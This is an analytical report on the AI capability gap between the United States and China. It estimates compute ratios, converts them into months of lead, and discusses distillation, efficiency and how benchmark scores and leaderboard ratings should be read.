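| Chips inside each country | 11 to 1 |
| Chips that each country's companies use, wherever they are | 8 to 1 |
| Chips available to the top five developers | 10 to 1 |
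| Memory bandwidth | 6 to 1 |

The ratio for the top developers has an 80 per cent interval of 6 to 18. The 80,000 Hours figure of 16 to one falls inside that range, so the two estimates may not conflict.

Chinese companies use more compute than China contains because they rent chips abroad. 80,000 Hours reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, though most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. The American lead is 11 to one when compute is counted by location and 8 to one when it is counted by the companies using it. If the American total were the same in both cases, Chinese companies would have a little over a quarter of their compute abroad. American companies use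 foreign data centres too, so this is only a rough estimate.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. It matters most for inference, or running a finished model. The chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each word, and they often spend longer waiting for data than calculating. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second, the usual basis for a compute total, don't accurately measure how much inference a stock of chips can do. The American advantage is still large when measured by bandwidth, but only about half as large as when measured by the count of chips inside each country.

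Even between two Nvidia chips, the performance ratio depends on the task. The Institute for Progress compared the H200 with Blackwell, the next generation, and found them nearly equal on many inference tasks, but Blackwell was up to five times better on the tasks that suited it best and 1.5 times better in training. A simple count of chips is an even less reliable measure. Banyan Hill, drawing on Epoch AI, reports that China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10 per cent of the computing power.

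Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. Suppose, using invented totals, that the United States has 25 million H100-equivalents and China has two million, not counting smuggled chips. Adding the smuggled chips to China's total would make the ratio about 11 to one under the low estimate and about seven to one under the high estimate.

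America's compute lead over China would be much larger if China had only the chips it could make. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* puts the American advantage at 50 to 100 times in producing compute, but only about ten times in access to it. It attributes the difference to Washington approving some chip sales to China, doing too little about smuggling, failing to stop foreign chip factories from supplying possible Chinese front companies, and letting Chinese developers rent the best chips through the cloud. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, find that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia.

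A compute ratio can change quickly when governments change export rules or start to enforce them. After the US government threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

### From a ratio to months

Capability grows roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of capability. Going from one million chips to two million helps about as much as going from two million to four million. Consistent with this pattern, Epoch AI found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise in roughly a straight line over time, while developers have been multiplying the compute they use. Algorithms also improved over the same years, so the straight line does not show how much of the gain came from chips.

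If every doubling is worth the same number of months, then:

lead in months = months per doubling × log₂(compute ratio)

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an earlier estimate from the Institute for Progress that the top American developers' compute advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. They had about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese developers, counting what the Chinese developers rented abroad, and the institute based its estimate on how capability had risen with compute in the past. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead. The institute also estimated that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about half of the 13 months.

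| Compute ratio | Doublings | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1 | 2.6 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 8 to 1 | 3.0 | 10 months | 5 months |
| 10 to 1 | 3.3 | 11 months | 5 months |
| 16 to 1 | 4.0 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 18 to 1 | 4.2 | 14 months | 7 months |

Converting a compute ratio into months of lead takes a logarithm, so a large difference in the ratio becomes a modest difference in the lead. Lanchester's square law has the opposite effect, turning a modest difference in numbers into a large difference in fighting strength. The top of Pilz and Khan's interval is three times the bottom, but that adds only about five months. In the smuggling example, going from 11 to one to seven to one makes a difference of only about two months. If American developers slowed down by giving up half their compute, that would shorten their lead by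 about three months by this conversion.

The calculation holds only if both sides have equally good algorithms at the same time and put the same share of their compute into their best models. The compute ratio must also have lasted long enough to affect finished models, because a developer that received its chips last month has not yet trained a model on them.

The pace of progress matters too, because the lead is measured in months. A value of 3.25 months per doubling implies that the leader's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that since April 2024 the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast as in the two years before. If progress sped up by as much again and each doubling still added the same number of points, a 16-fold advantage would put the leader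 just as many points ahead, but that would equal a lead of about seven months instead of 13.

Other writers use different rates. Astral Codex Ten, the source of the ten-to-one figure, equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* associates a tenfold advantage with a lead of about eight months and cites an industry estimate that ending distillation would add another seven. Together these make 15 months, or 4.5 per doubling, which is higher than the institute's other estimate implies.

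*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much lower rate. It looks at the models that used the least training compute to reach each level of capability. By one way of combining the results, the compute needed to reach a given level halves about every two months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present models in less than seven months, even without new chips. The rate covers anything that reduced the compute needed to train later models, so it probably includes some of the benefit of distillation.

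At these rates, a ten-to-one compute advantage gives a lead of seven months to two years. Converting compute into lead time is therefore less certain than counting chips, and more accurate counts would do little to narrow the range.

The 16-to-one estimate implies a lead of 6.5 months after distillation, close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. But ChinaTalk thinks the true gap is about two months larger, because American developers keep their best models in-house for longer. With Pilz and Khan's newer ratio of ten to one, the predicted lead falls to about five months. The prediction could therefore be off by three or four months, a large error for a lead of only about nine.

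### Distillation and other ways to follow

A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so it relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half their compute for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip much of this work by sending a stronger model a very large number of questions, recording the answers and any visible reasoning, and training its own model to imitate them.

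The method can be very effective. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

The technique is neither new nor unique to China. Toner (2026) cites a 2015 paper on it in testimony to the US Senate, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry practice. American companies object when competitors use it on their models without permission.

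If distillation recovers 6.5 months, it is equivalent to two doublings of compute, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The evidence for that figure is thin, because the Institute for Progress had to rely on a few cases such as DeepSeek's experiments, in which small models learned from a larger one made by the same company. A Chinese developer trying to match the best American model faces a much harder task. War on the Rocks warns that separating distillation from the other causes of China's progress would be complex. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, denies that any of Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design.

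China's lag also depends on whether distillation recovers half of any lead or a fixed 6.5 months. At a compute ratio of 16 to one, both assumptions give the same lag. At six to one, China would be about four months behind if distillation recovered half the lead, but only about two if it recovered 6.5 months. At 100 to one, the lag would be about 11 months in the first case and 15 in the second.

The Institute for Progress notes that a model learns less from distillation when it is much smaller than its teacher, so a developer limited to smaller models by a chip shortage gains less from each answer it collects. Tighter chip controls could therefore set China back more than the formula predicts, because they would also weaken distillation.

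ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", which in cycling means saving energy by riding close behind another cyclist. A follower can learn which methods work before paying to try them. It can also buy training data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning months later for much less. Some ideas spread through research papers and gossip, and spies may steal others. All this would make the benefit of being second larger than the 6.5 months the Institute for Progress attributed to distillation.

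Access to foreign chips may help China at least as much. If China had only the chips it makes, it would face a compute ratio of 50 or 100 to one and be 18 to 22 months behind, before accounting for distillation. With the chips it also buys, smuggles and rents, the ratio is ten to one and the lag is 11 months. By this conversion, foreign chips shorten the lag by roughly seven to 11 months.

A model trained to imitate another has little left to learn from it once it has caught up. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to Chinese media, one reason was that he believed distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to overtake Anthropic. A follower might still be dangerous or commercially successful without overtaking anyone. The Center for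 a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that Chinese developers keep what they learn from each generation of American models, and that those gains could soon help them automate their own research.

American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at extracting hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to below 1 per cent. Neither figure measures how much these defences will weaken Chinese models. Resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary.

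Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, its actions are visible, so a competitor can record them and use the tests to check which ones worked. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese developer MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, and concentrated on this kind of work.

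### Differences in efficiency

The conversion would also fail if one side got much more capability from each chip. *Is there "Secret Sauce"*, a paper from February 2026, reports that developers differ by up to 61-fold in compute efficiency. That is nearly six doublings, or about 19 months at 3.25 months per doubling. A developer with that advantage would still be ahead with one-sixteenth of its rival's compute.

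However, that figure is a maximum, and comparing a very efficient developer with a very inefficient one reveals little about the leading developers in each country. The conversion from compute to capability would fail between the United States and China only if the best Chinese developers were far more efficient than the best American ones. Astral Codex Ten found no strong evidence of this in the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released by late 2025.

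Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that developers with little compute will out-innovate those with more. A developer with less compute can run fewer experiments, so it has fewer chances to find a better method. The benefits of some methods also appear only in large training runs, which it can seldom carry out. It cannot count on having better researchers either, because richer companies can compete for them too.

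Scarcity can still push researchers towards efficiency. Chan says limited access to compute and capital is one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models. DeepSeek, for example, developed Multi-head Latent Attention, a method that makes models more efficient. A company with plenty of chips may have less reason to look for such savings.

An efficient method helps its inventor keep a lead only while nobody else uses it. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download, so American companies can study their methods and apply them with more chips. American developers publish much less. Some of their methods leak, but the open exchange of ideas probably preserves the American compute advantage more than it offsets it.

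An efficiency advantage could still decide who is ahead for a while. If a Chinese developer found a method that was four times as efficient and American companies needed six months to copy it, the method would offset 6.5 months of lag during that time, which is most of the present lag. The case for counting compute therefore depends on the AI Futures Project's argument that algorithms spread quickly.

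### Projects and customers

No developer trains a model on all the chips in its country, so converting a national compute ratio into a lead in months requires care. The AI Futures Project compared Google with DeepSeek at a ratio of 15 to one, which gives a lead of nearly 13 months. Its scenario had a ratio of 1.5 or two to one between the leading projects in each country, which gives a lead of only two or three months. Changing which projects are compared changes the estimated lead by about ten months, twice as much as moving from one end of Pilz and Khan's interval to the other.

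China could narrow the ratio between projects by combining its companies' chips, as the AI Futures Project imagined, but the companies' spending shows little sign of this. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. At least one of them therefore had less than a twentieth of Anthropic's compute budget, which would put it more than 14 months behind on compute alone. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, which SpaceX owns.

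Gathering Chinese companies' chips into one project would be difficult because the companies use different chips and software, and those that gave up their compute would have to stop their own research. A government might accept this for one important model, but the project would leave fewer chips to run AI workers.

Developers also divide their compute between research and customers. The Institute for Progress says that leading companies now use more of it to develop the next generation of models than to serve the public. Suppose an American developer has ten units of compute and uses 40 per cent of them for customers, while a Chinese developer has one unit and uses 10 per cent. The American developer has six units left for research and the Chinese developer 0.9. The ratio of their research compute is less than seven to one, compared with ten to one for their total compute, and the predicted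 lead falls from 11 months to nine.

The difference could also go the other way. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. If ByteDance has a tenth of OpenAI's compute and serving each user takes about as much compute, ByteDance has to use a much larger share of its compute to serve customers. A company that releases an open-weight model can let others pay to run it, but it gives up revenue it could have used to buy more chips.

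Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. A model has to produce a huge number of attempts to learn from the successful ones, and producing them is inference. Now that American companies spend more than half their compute on such techniques, the six-to-one ratio in memory bandwidth may matter for research as well as for serving customers. If it were the right ratio for research, the lead from compute alone would be about eight months rather than 11.

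### What the new rental rule would test

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators that already provide such services must get permission by February 17, 2027 to continue, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. If the US government refuses most requests, the rule will provide one of the best tests so far of how much compute adds to capability.

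Pilz and Khan's ratios suggest that if Chinese companies lost all their foreign chips, the effect on China as a whole would be modest. The ratio by use would rise from about eight to one towards 11 to one. That is slightly less than half a doubling, so it should eventually add about a month and a half to China's lag.

The effect on a single company could be much larger. A developer with three-quarters of its compute abroad would lose two doublings, or 6.5 months. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin quotes, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas data centres. If Moonshot fell far behind while developers with more chips in China did not, that would be good evidence that compute matters for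 individual companies, and that much of its effect does not show up in a national ratio.

American companies' attempts to stop distillation complicate the test, because Chinese models could fall behind for either reason. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months if the crackdown slows Chinese developers further. The conversion predicts a lag of about 11 months if they lose both sources of help.

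The timing of any slowdown may help show whether progress came mainly from distillation or compute. Chan told Lin that limits on distillation would soon affect post-training, the later stage when developers refine a model for particular tasks. Limits on rented chips would mainly affect pretraining, the large training run that gives a new model its basic abilities. Small updates should therefore be affected first if distillation was the main source of progress, while major new models should be affected more if compute was.

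Comparing companies would also help separate the effects of compute and distillation. ByteDance rents chips abroad, but Zhang has banned distillation from other companies' models. If the ban has worked, a sudden slowdown at ByteDance would suggest a shortage of compute. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that it is struggling with the new defences against distillation. If DeepSeek slowed down while its chip supply held steady, reduced access to distillation would be the more likely cause.

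The rule's effect will take time to show. Reuters reported only a week after the rule took effect that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule, but a large model takes months to develop, so the delay may have begun before the rule did. Even if Chinese developers stopped improving, their lag would grow by only one month each month. If from February 2027 they improved half as fast as American developers did at the same stage, a seven-month lag would not reach 11 months until October. By then Huawei may have replaced some of the lost compute, which would make the rule's effect look smaller than it was.

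## What a gap in test scores means

The lag of about seven months between Chinese and American models is calculated from test scores. Other calculations published in 2026 put China 2.7 per cent behind, 6 per cent behind, or at 47 points to America's 65. These figures measure different things in different units, and the 2.7 per cent has no meaning as a percentage.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

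Developers seldom run two models on exactly the same tests, so comparing average scores would penalise a model that took harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, related by this formula:

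expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models pass that level. Epoch AI's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit the known scores. It uses no information about a model's compute, developer or release date.

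Under this formula, the same difference in ability can produce a large score gap on one test and a tiny one on another. ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) have the same difficulty, about 145, but different slopes. The table compares models with abilities of 140 and 150 on both tests, and on an invented easy test with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope as ARC-AGI.

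| Test | Model at 140 | Model at 150 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 25% | 72% | 47 points |
| WeirdML | 39% | 59% | 20 points |
| Invented easy test | 98.5% | 99.8% | 1.3 points |

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI first adjusts the results so that random guessing earns zero. It also corrects for faulty questions where it knows how many there are. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, about four in ten had errors.

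Epoch AI set the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

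### Reading a lag in months

To calculate the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last day on which the best American score was no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese models scored about 145. American models had passed that level eight months earlier, on April 16, when OpenAI released o3, which scores nearly 147. By mid-December, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154, almost nine points above the Chinese models. By the rule of thumb from the index's launch, it could complete tasks about three times as long as they could.

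The lag grows until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

A small difference in score can change the lag by months. If the best Chinese model in December 2025 had scored half a point more, Epoch AI would have treated it as equal to o3, and the lag would have been up to three months shorter. The scores are not precise enough to separate models half a point apart. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145.3, but its 90 per cent interval runs from about 140 to 153, which extends above GPT-5's score. The seven-month average is more reliable than the lag on any one day.

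### The readings of 2026

Other organisations used different tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* relied on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, appears to have used scores from LiveBench, a public ranking of models, judging by *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported the November scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into an index.

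| Who measured | Date of the data | Method | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Many benchmarks merged into one scale | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Votes between pairs of answers | 39 rating points, reported as 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Benchmark scores | 6% |
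| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Many benchmarks merged into one score | 65 points to 47 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the units. On CAISI's rating scale, every 200 points triples the odds that a model solves a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. A plain average of the nine benchmarks gives GPT-5.5 87 per cent and DeepSeek's model 72 per cent, which is 17 per cent lower. The eight-month lag comes from the same tests.

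The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. In mathematics, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were never more than three points apart, because both got nearly everything right. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44. On a set of hacking challenges, they scored 71 and 32.

The lag also varies by model and by field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the Epoch index for hacking and put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. In July, another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, went to the top of Arena's coding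 ranking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

In early September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By November, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind. American companies had released stronger models, but Artificial Analysis had also switched to a different set of tests, including one of how often a model makes things up. The top score on the old version of the index had been about 63, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 53 on the new one. Nobody can tell from the two gaps alone how much of the increase came from the models and how much from the tests.

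Keeping the same tests for years would not solve the problem. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure all past models on one set of tests, because every benchmark suits models from a particular era. An old test becomes too easy to distinguish between the best models, and a new one may be too hard to distinguish between earlier ones. Epoch AI's method can link old tests to new ones through models that have taken both.

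The estimates in months agree much better than the percentages. CAISI found lags of six and eight months, and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for the leading Chinese open-weight models. The percentages range from 2.7 to 28, where the 28 comes from expressing 47 as a percentage shortfall from 65. A lag depends only on which American model a Chinese one has matched and when that American model came out, so stretching or shifting the scoring scale doesn't change it.

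### Why 2.7 per cent has no meaning as a ratio

Arena converts its votes into ratings like those of chess players, known as Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model's answer:

leader's win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. The 39-point difference implies that voters would prefer Claude in about 56 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7 per cent comes from dividing 39 by 1,464.

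Expressing a gap in leaderboard ratings as a percentage makes no sense, because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) point out in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that the votes determine the ratings only up to a constant added to all of them. Changing that constant changes the percentage but none of the predictions.

| Change to every rating | Leader | Follower | Gap as a percentage | Leader's win rate |
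|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 61% | 56% |

Temperature works the same way. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since converting the temperatures to 68°F and 50°F changes the ratio.

The votes do support the claim that the gap narrowed. According to Fortune (2026), the best American model had more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A difference of over 300 points gives the higher-scoring model a win rate of at least 85 per cent, so a fall to 56 per cent is large. But the votes only show which answers people prefer, and voters may not notice when a stronger model is right about something difficult.

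Percentage gaps on the Epoch index would be just as meaningless. The December 2025 scores of 154 and 145.3 were 6 per cent apart. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 50 instead of 150 and kept the same spacing between scores, the gap would have been 19 per cent.

Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage is better, since a score of zero on a right-or-wrong test means the model got nothing right, but it can still mislead. By October the group's figure had fallen to about 3 per cent, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the lowest on record. Inc. Russia gave LiveBench scores of 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models therefore lost 16.6 and 18.9 points out of 100, which means DeepSeek's lost 14 per cent more. A user who wanted answers might call the models nearly equal, but the difference would be noticeable to one who had to pay for every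 mistake.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

A bounded metric is a measure with a ceiling, such as a test marked out of 100. As models improve, their scores approach the ceiling, so the gap between those scores must eventually shrink, even if one developer has far more compute.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, used a related argument to predict that AI models would converge. They imagined one developer who spends the same amount on training every year and another who multiplies spending by about 3.6 every year. With better chips and algorithms, the first developer's effective compute grows about fourfold a year and the second's about 14-fold, so after five years the second has nearly 600 times as much. Yet by their formula, the gap in how well the two models predict text is widest after a little over three years and then closes, because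 each further increase in compute improves prediction by less. With an older estimate of how prediction improves with compute, the gap is widest after about ten years.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also worked on, showed that this conclusion depends on the measure. Suppose the two developers' effective compute after t years is aᵗ and bᵗ times the starting amount, with b greater than a and both greater than 1. They assume that performance changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. They then prove two results:

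- If the measure has a ceiling, the gap shrinks towards zero. Both developers approach the same maximum, and the one that gets there first has nowhere further to go.
- If it has no ceiling, the gap shrinks towards zero only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given a technical condition that rules out erratic growth). That is extremely slow, since squaring the amount of compute adds only a constant to log log C.

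The table applies this to several kinds of measure, where C is compute.

| How performance rises with compute | Example | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling | Percentage of answers right; win rate against a fixed opponent | Closes |
| In line with log log C | None in common use | Settles at a constant |
| In line with log C | Index points; Elo ratings in some games | Grows steadily |
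| As a power of C | Length of task a model can finish | Grows faster and faster |

These results assume that the ratio of the richer developer's compute to the poorer one's keeps rising. If the American compute advantage over China stayed at ten to one, the gap in index points would not change, because log 10C − log C is always log 10.

The same difference in ability can look small on one measure and large on another. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 98 per cent of the time and another 96 per cent. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first model finishes 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰) and the second only 13 per cent. The longest task a model can finish half the time has log 0.5 / log p steps, where p is its success rate per step.

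In the table, both models later cut their errors to a twentieth.

| | Success per step | Success on 50 steps | Longest task finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model now | 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| Weaker model now | 96% | 13% | 17 steps |
| Stronger model later | 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |
| Weaker model later | 99.8% | 90% | 346 steps |

The gap per step falls from two points to a tenth of a point, and the gap on 50-step tasks falls from 23 points to five. But the gap in task length grows from 17 steps to nearly 350. Someone could accurately report either that the weaker model has almost caught up or that it is further behind than ever, depending on the measure they use.

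Producing these per-step gaps can take a lot of compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's errors requires about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts errors by about 30 per cent. If the leader succeeds on 98 per cent of steps, a rival with a tenth of the compute and equally good algorithms would succeed on a little over 97 per cent. The leader would then complete 36 per cent of 50-step tasks and the rival 24 per cent.

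The 50-step calculation probably exaggerates the difference for models that check their work, because they can catch and fix mistakes. It also assumes that the steps are independent, but in a real task, an early misunderstanding can make all the later steps wrong.

Which measure to use depends on what the user needs. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks the model's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. Because a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, this engineer will eventually have little reason to pay for the best model. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job, and will keep noticing the difference between the best model and the rest.

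Governments face a similar choice with export controls. If a rival needs only to do well on a bounded measure, restricting its access to chips will delay it but not stop it, as long as its compute keeps growing. If the measure is unbounded, the restrictions could preserve a gap indefinitely.

These results have two limits when applied to the American lead over China. First, they concern the long run, and even on a bounded measure the gap usually widens before it closes, perhaps for years. Second, they do not cover winner-take-all contests. Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program is no more useful against people, but it may still win a match against another program even if it is only slightly better.

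### What the scores leave out

CAISI's eight-month figure, like other lags between release dates, leaves out models that companies have finished but not released. If American companies hold a finished model for three months before release and Chinese companies hold one for one month, a seven-month lag between releases means a nine-month lag between the dates the models were finished.

In its July assessment, CAISI also tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had a more restricted release. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview scored 57. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubled the American lead on the test, from 19 points to 36.

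Developers can also make a model look better than it is by training it on the test questions, reporting only flattering results or tuning it to a particular ranking. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. American companies have also been accused of inflating their results. According to Stanford HAI, critics said that Meta had used specialised versions of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings and might have trained it on test questions, which Meta disputed. Prompts affect scores too. GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics.

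A model that does well on public tests and badly on private ones isn't necessarily tuned to the public ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and 44 on the private PortBench. That gap looks suspicious because GPT-5.5 scored 81 and 78. But OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same scores as DeepSeek's model, 73 and 41. PortBench may be better than SWE-Bench Verified at separating strong models from weaker ones.

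Rankings may also influence what developers work on. Raman and colleagues studied Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. They compared how far a developer trailed its best rival in a category with how much its next model improved there. For every 10 points further a developer trailed, its next model gained an extra 4.8 points on average. The pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

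Over roughly the same period, from July 2024 to September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53 per cent, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66 per cent. Ratings have no natural zero, but a gap of zero means that two models are rated equally, so it is valid to express changes in the gap as percentages.

If developers focus on the categories where a public ranking shows them behind, the gap will close faster in the categories people measure than in those they don't. A narrow gap on Arena could then exist alongside a wide one in, say, running a factory. However, Raman and colleagues do not show that the rankings caused the improvement. A developer that is behind in mathematics may have more easy gains left there, and would make them even without a public ranking. They also found that some strengths and weaknesses lasted throughout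 the period, so developers had not all copied one another.

### What better tests can correct

Private tests make tuning much harder, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. CAISI built PortBench itself and committed to its full set of benchmarks before it had the results, so it could not pick only the benchmarks that made DeepSeek look bad. It also ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

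A company gains little by tuning its model to one benchmark if an index combines 30. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent rankings that publish them whether or not the developer likes them. The index protects less against tuning for new or obscure models, since a model can enter with only four scores. Epoch AI accepts that tuning can still lead it to overrate some models, and that a specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its own field.

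Private tests also require trust in the tester, because outsiders cannot inspect the questions. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI, as a government body, probably had a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the American lead widening, while the Artificial Analysis index at the time showed it roughly steady. But CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is close to the average Epoch AI calculated from mostly public results. If tuning to public tests had hidden most of China's lag, the private tests should have shown a much larger one.

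## How large a lead would have to be to decide a contest

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technology and other strengths great enough for one actor to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that only such an advantage would make AI development a race, because a race has a finish. Competition for higher GDP is not a race in this sense, since nobody can win it once and for all. If the leader's advantage is smaller, a country that comes second can still catch up later.

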